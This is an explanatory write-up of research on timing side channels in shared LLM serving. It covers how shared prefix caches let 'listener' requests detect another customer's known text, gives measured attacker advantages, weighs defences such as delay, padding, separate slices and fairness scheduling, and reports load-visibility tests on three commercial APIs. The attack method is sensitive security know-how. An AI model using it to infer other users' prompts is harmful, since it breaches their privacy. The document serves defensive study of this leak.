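The attack reveals only that somebody recently used a text the attacker already knows. On a busy server, it does not reconstruct an unknown prompt piece by piece. Larger token budgets make short texts harder to detect. On a GPU with a default budget of 8,192 tokens, the attacker's advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45. At very high load, the server often discards the victim's text before the attacker can test for it. Sun and Xiao did not try the attack on a commercial service.

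### The limit on sharing the savings

A defence that only makes a cache hit look like a miss leaves this leak open. Sun and Xiao gave the attacker no information about the guess's own response, but the attacker still gained an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 from the listeners on vLLM and SGLang. Isonomy's prediction mode has the same gap because it does not change the GPU schedule.

Adding random delay to every reply works poorly, because an attacker can send a burst of requests and average out the delay across the replies. Reducing the attacker's advantage to 0.1 took an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, which is 9 to 16 times the timing shift it was meant to hide. Spacing out admissions helps when other requests arrive in the gaps, but on an idle server the attack still worked perfectly with 30 milliseconds between requests.

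Restricting cache sharing can create new signals. CacheSolidarity flags the point where a second customer's text stops matching someone else's. If the victim's request leaves a flag, its position determines how much of an attacker's later guess can hit the cache. Sun and Xiao detected this signal with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

They also prove a general limit on what customers can gain. Suppose an attacker can tell with an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$ whether one customer's copy of a text was real or replaced by random text. Now take another customer who benefits because $k$ others have sent the same text. Replacing those copies one at a time changes what this customer observes by at most $\varepsilon$ per replacement. After $k$ replacements, nobody else's text is left to share. If the customer's latency can vary over a range of at most $R$ seconds, then

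$$\text{average time gained from sharing} \le R\,k\,\varepsilon$$

With $R = 2$, $k = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the customer can gain at most 0.1 seconds on average. If no leakage is allowed, the customer gains nothing. The result applies to customers within the attacker's rate limits and assumes that the other customers' later behaviour does not reveal what they sent.

The provider can still save energy by reusing cached work across customers while hiding the time saved. Sun and Xiao describe a simulated copy of the scheduler that treats every cache hit between customers as a miss. The real GPU skips the cached work but waits until the simulated step would have ended, so every customer's reply leaves at the simulated time. This leaks nothing on one instance if the simulated steps are always long enough for the real work to finish, replies leave exactly on time, and a request's output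 does not depend on the rest of its batch. But the GPU sits idle for the time it saves, so the provider cannot serve more requests.

Even the idle time is hard to hide. In a test of the GPU arithmetic alone, steps ran faster after a pause. Adding 2% to each step's planned duration still left an attacker with an advantage of 0.55, and adding 5% hid the difference in one run but not in a repeat with a different calibration.

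The provider also has to add the margin to every step that might contain a hit, because adding it only after real hits would reveal them. A 1,024-token hit saves 68 milliseconds once. If the provider knows the length of a 156-millisecond step to within 0.77%, the margin is 1.2 milliseconds per step, which cancels that saving after about 57 steps, or 9 seconds.

Sun and Xiao therefore recommend separate cache salts for customers who do not trust one another.

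### Filling the batch with dummy work

A provider could hide one customer's activity from others in the batch by padding every processing step to the same size. When a cache hit lets the server skip part of a prompt, the server can process dummy tokens in its place. Requests queued behind that prompt then finish when they would have after a cache miss, but the hit no longer saves any GPU work. Isonomy's execution mode reduces this waste by processing another customer's tokens instead of some of the dummies, but that customer's request then finishes early, which an observer might detect.

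Hiding all activity, not just hits, requires adding dummies whenever a batch has room. The slowdown depends on the stage. Suppose an instance is producing 32 answers at once and a decode step takes 36 milliseconds. If the same instance also handles prefill and pads every step to its full budget of 2,048 tokens, each step takes about 156 milliseconds, as on the L40S. Each answer is then generated at less than a quarter of its former speed.

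Padding adds much less delay on an instance that handles only decode. Most of a decode step is spent loading data from memory, so a step might take 30 milliseconds with one answer in the batch and 36 with 32. Always running 32 answers, real or dummy, would then slow a lone customer by only 20%. The dummies would need realistic context lengths, because attention takes longer for long texts. Each customer would also need a reserved place in the batch, because waiting for a free place reveals that others are active.

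### Separate steps and separate machines

Giving each customer their own time slices removes the shared batch altogether. With the same illustrative figures, 32 customers who share a step get 32 tokens every 36 milliseconds, or about 889 tokens per second. If each has a separate 30-millisecond step, a full round takes

$$32 \times 30 = 960 \text{ milliseconds}$$

and the GPU produces about 33 tokens per second. Throughput falls about 27-fold, and each customer waits almost a second for every token. The server also has to leave unused slices empty. If it skipped them, the length of a round would reveal how many customers were active.

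Separating customers reduces throughput less when each has enough requests to fill a batch. If four companies have eight requests each and step time grows linearly with the number of requests, an eight-request step takes about 31.4 milliseconds. Four separate steps take about 125 milliseconds, compared with 36 for one shared step, so throughput falls about 3.5-fold. A company that always has 32 requests in progress could use its own machine with no loss of throughput. Separate steps also waste less capacity in prefill, because one long prompt can fill a step.

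Running prefill and decode on separate machines protects the pace of other customers' answers but does not stop the listener attack. Each listener asks for only one token, so the whole measurement takes place in the prefill queue. Answers sharing the decode machine also still slow one another slightly, with each extra answer in the example lengthening a step by about 0.2 milliseconds.

### Limiting how much one customer can delay another

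Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, address the same interference as a performance problem. They compare each customer's service with what they would get from a fixed, equal share of the hardware. If a token would take $d$ seconds in that isolated case, their system, FairInference, guarantees it within

$$d + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a delay the provider chooses. The guarantee applies to customers who stay within their fair share. The scheduler gives every token a deadline and serves the customers closest to missing theirs first. It also protects some of a customer's cached data from eviction if recomputing it would take too long.

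In a test with one heavy customer, the other customer waited 3.2 seconds for the first token with FairInference and 66 times as long with ordinary SGLang.

The guarantee only limits how late a token can arrive, so it does not close the timing channel. Sun and Xiao point out that a cache hit can still produce tokens early. If $d$ is 0.5 seconds and $\delta$ is 1 second, the first token may arrive at any time up to 1.5 seconds, so a 68-millisecond shift can easily occur within the limit. Setting $\delta$ to zero would amount to a fixed partition of the hardware, and Bali and colleagues note that this uses the GPU poorly.

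The gateway could instead hold every token until its deadline, then release it immediately. If the server never missed a deadline, and calculated each one only from the customer's own requests and a fixed share of the hardware, other customers in the batch would have no visible effect on when tokens arrived. However, customers would always get the slowest service the guarantee allows, even when the server had little other work.

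### Whether customers of large services can see each other

These measures may be unnecessary if a service is large enough that customers cannot detect one another's work. Sun and Xiao define the load visibility of a request as the attacker's advantage in telling, from their own listeners, whether that request was present or absent. Let $O_h$, $O_m$ and $O_0$ be what the listeners observe when a guess hits, misses or is never sent. Then

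$$\mathrm{TV}(O_h, O_m) \le \mathrm{TV}(O_h, O_0) + \mathrm{TV}(O_m, O_0)$$

If the listeners can barely detect the guess, they can barely tell whether it hit the cache. Any customer can measure load visibility, because doing so does not require a shared cache.

Sun and Xiao measured it on three commercial APIs, with one model from each company: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In each trial, they sent one request with either a very long prompt or a 64-token one, chosen at random. They sent four short listener requests just before it and 16 just after. The table shows how much later the first token arrived for the long prompt than for the 64-token one, and the 95% upper bounds on the listeners' advantage.

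| Service | Long prompt | Delay to its own first token | Bound for one listener | Bound for the whole burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 131,000 tokens | 1.4 s | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| OpenAI | 98,000 tokens | 0.38 s | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Gemini | 98,000 tokens | 0.76 s | 0.035 | 0.148 |

All these bounds are within measurement noise, even though the long prompts took more work, as their own first-token times show. On Anthropic's service, replies within one burst typically varied by 100 to 190 milliseconds, which would make the small shifts seen in the laboratory hard to detect.

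The single-listener results are strong evidence against an easy attack. If a guess is no more visible than the long prompt was, doubling the largest bound gives an advantage of at most 0.074 for detecting a hit, so an attacker using one listener would be right at most 53.7% of the time. The burst results rule out much less, because doubling Gemini's bound gives 0.296, which would allow an attacker to be right up to 65% of the time.

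The largest uncertainty is whether the listeners ran on the same instance as the guess, which the laboratory attack requires. In most of these trials, they could have done so only by chance. Sun and Xiao therefore ran another test in which all the requests began with the same cached text, to make the gateway more likely to send them to the same instance. OpenAI sends such requests to machines that hold the text, but Anthropic and Google do not document whether they do the same. The listeners again showed nothing beyond noise. However, each service had only about 196 trials, and OpenAI's single-listener bound was 0.129 to 0.138.

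The tests measured first-token times, so they do not show whether other requests in the batch affect the gaps between later tokens. They also covered only one small, fast model per company, and an attacker could wait until the server is unusually quiet. A provider can run a stricter test than its customers can, because it can put the requests that measure timing on the same instance as the long prompt and run the test when the server is quiet.
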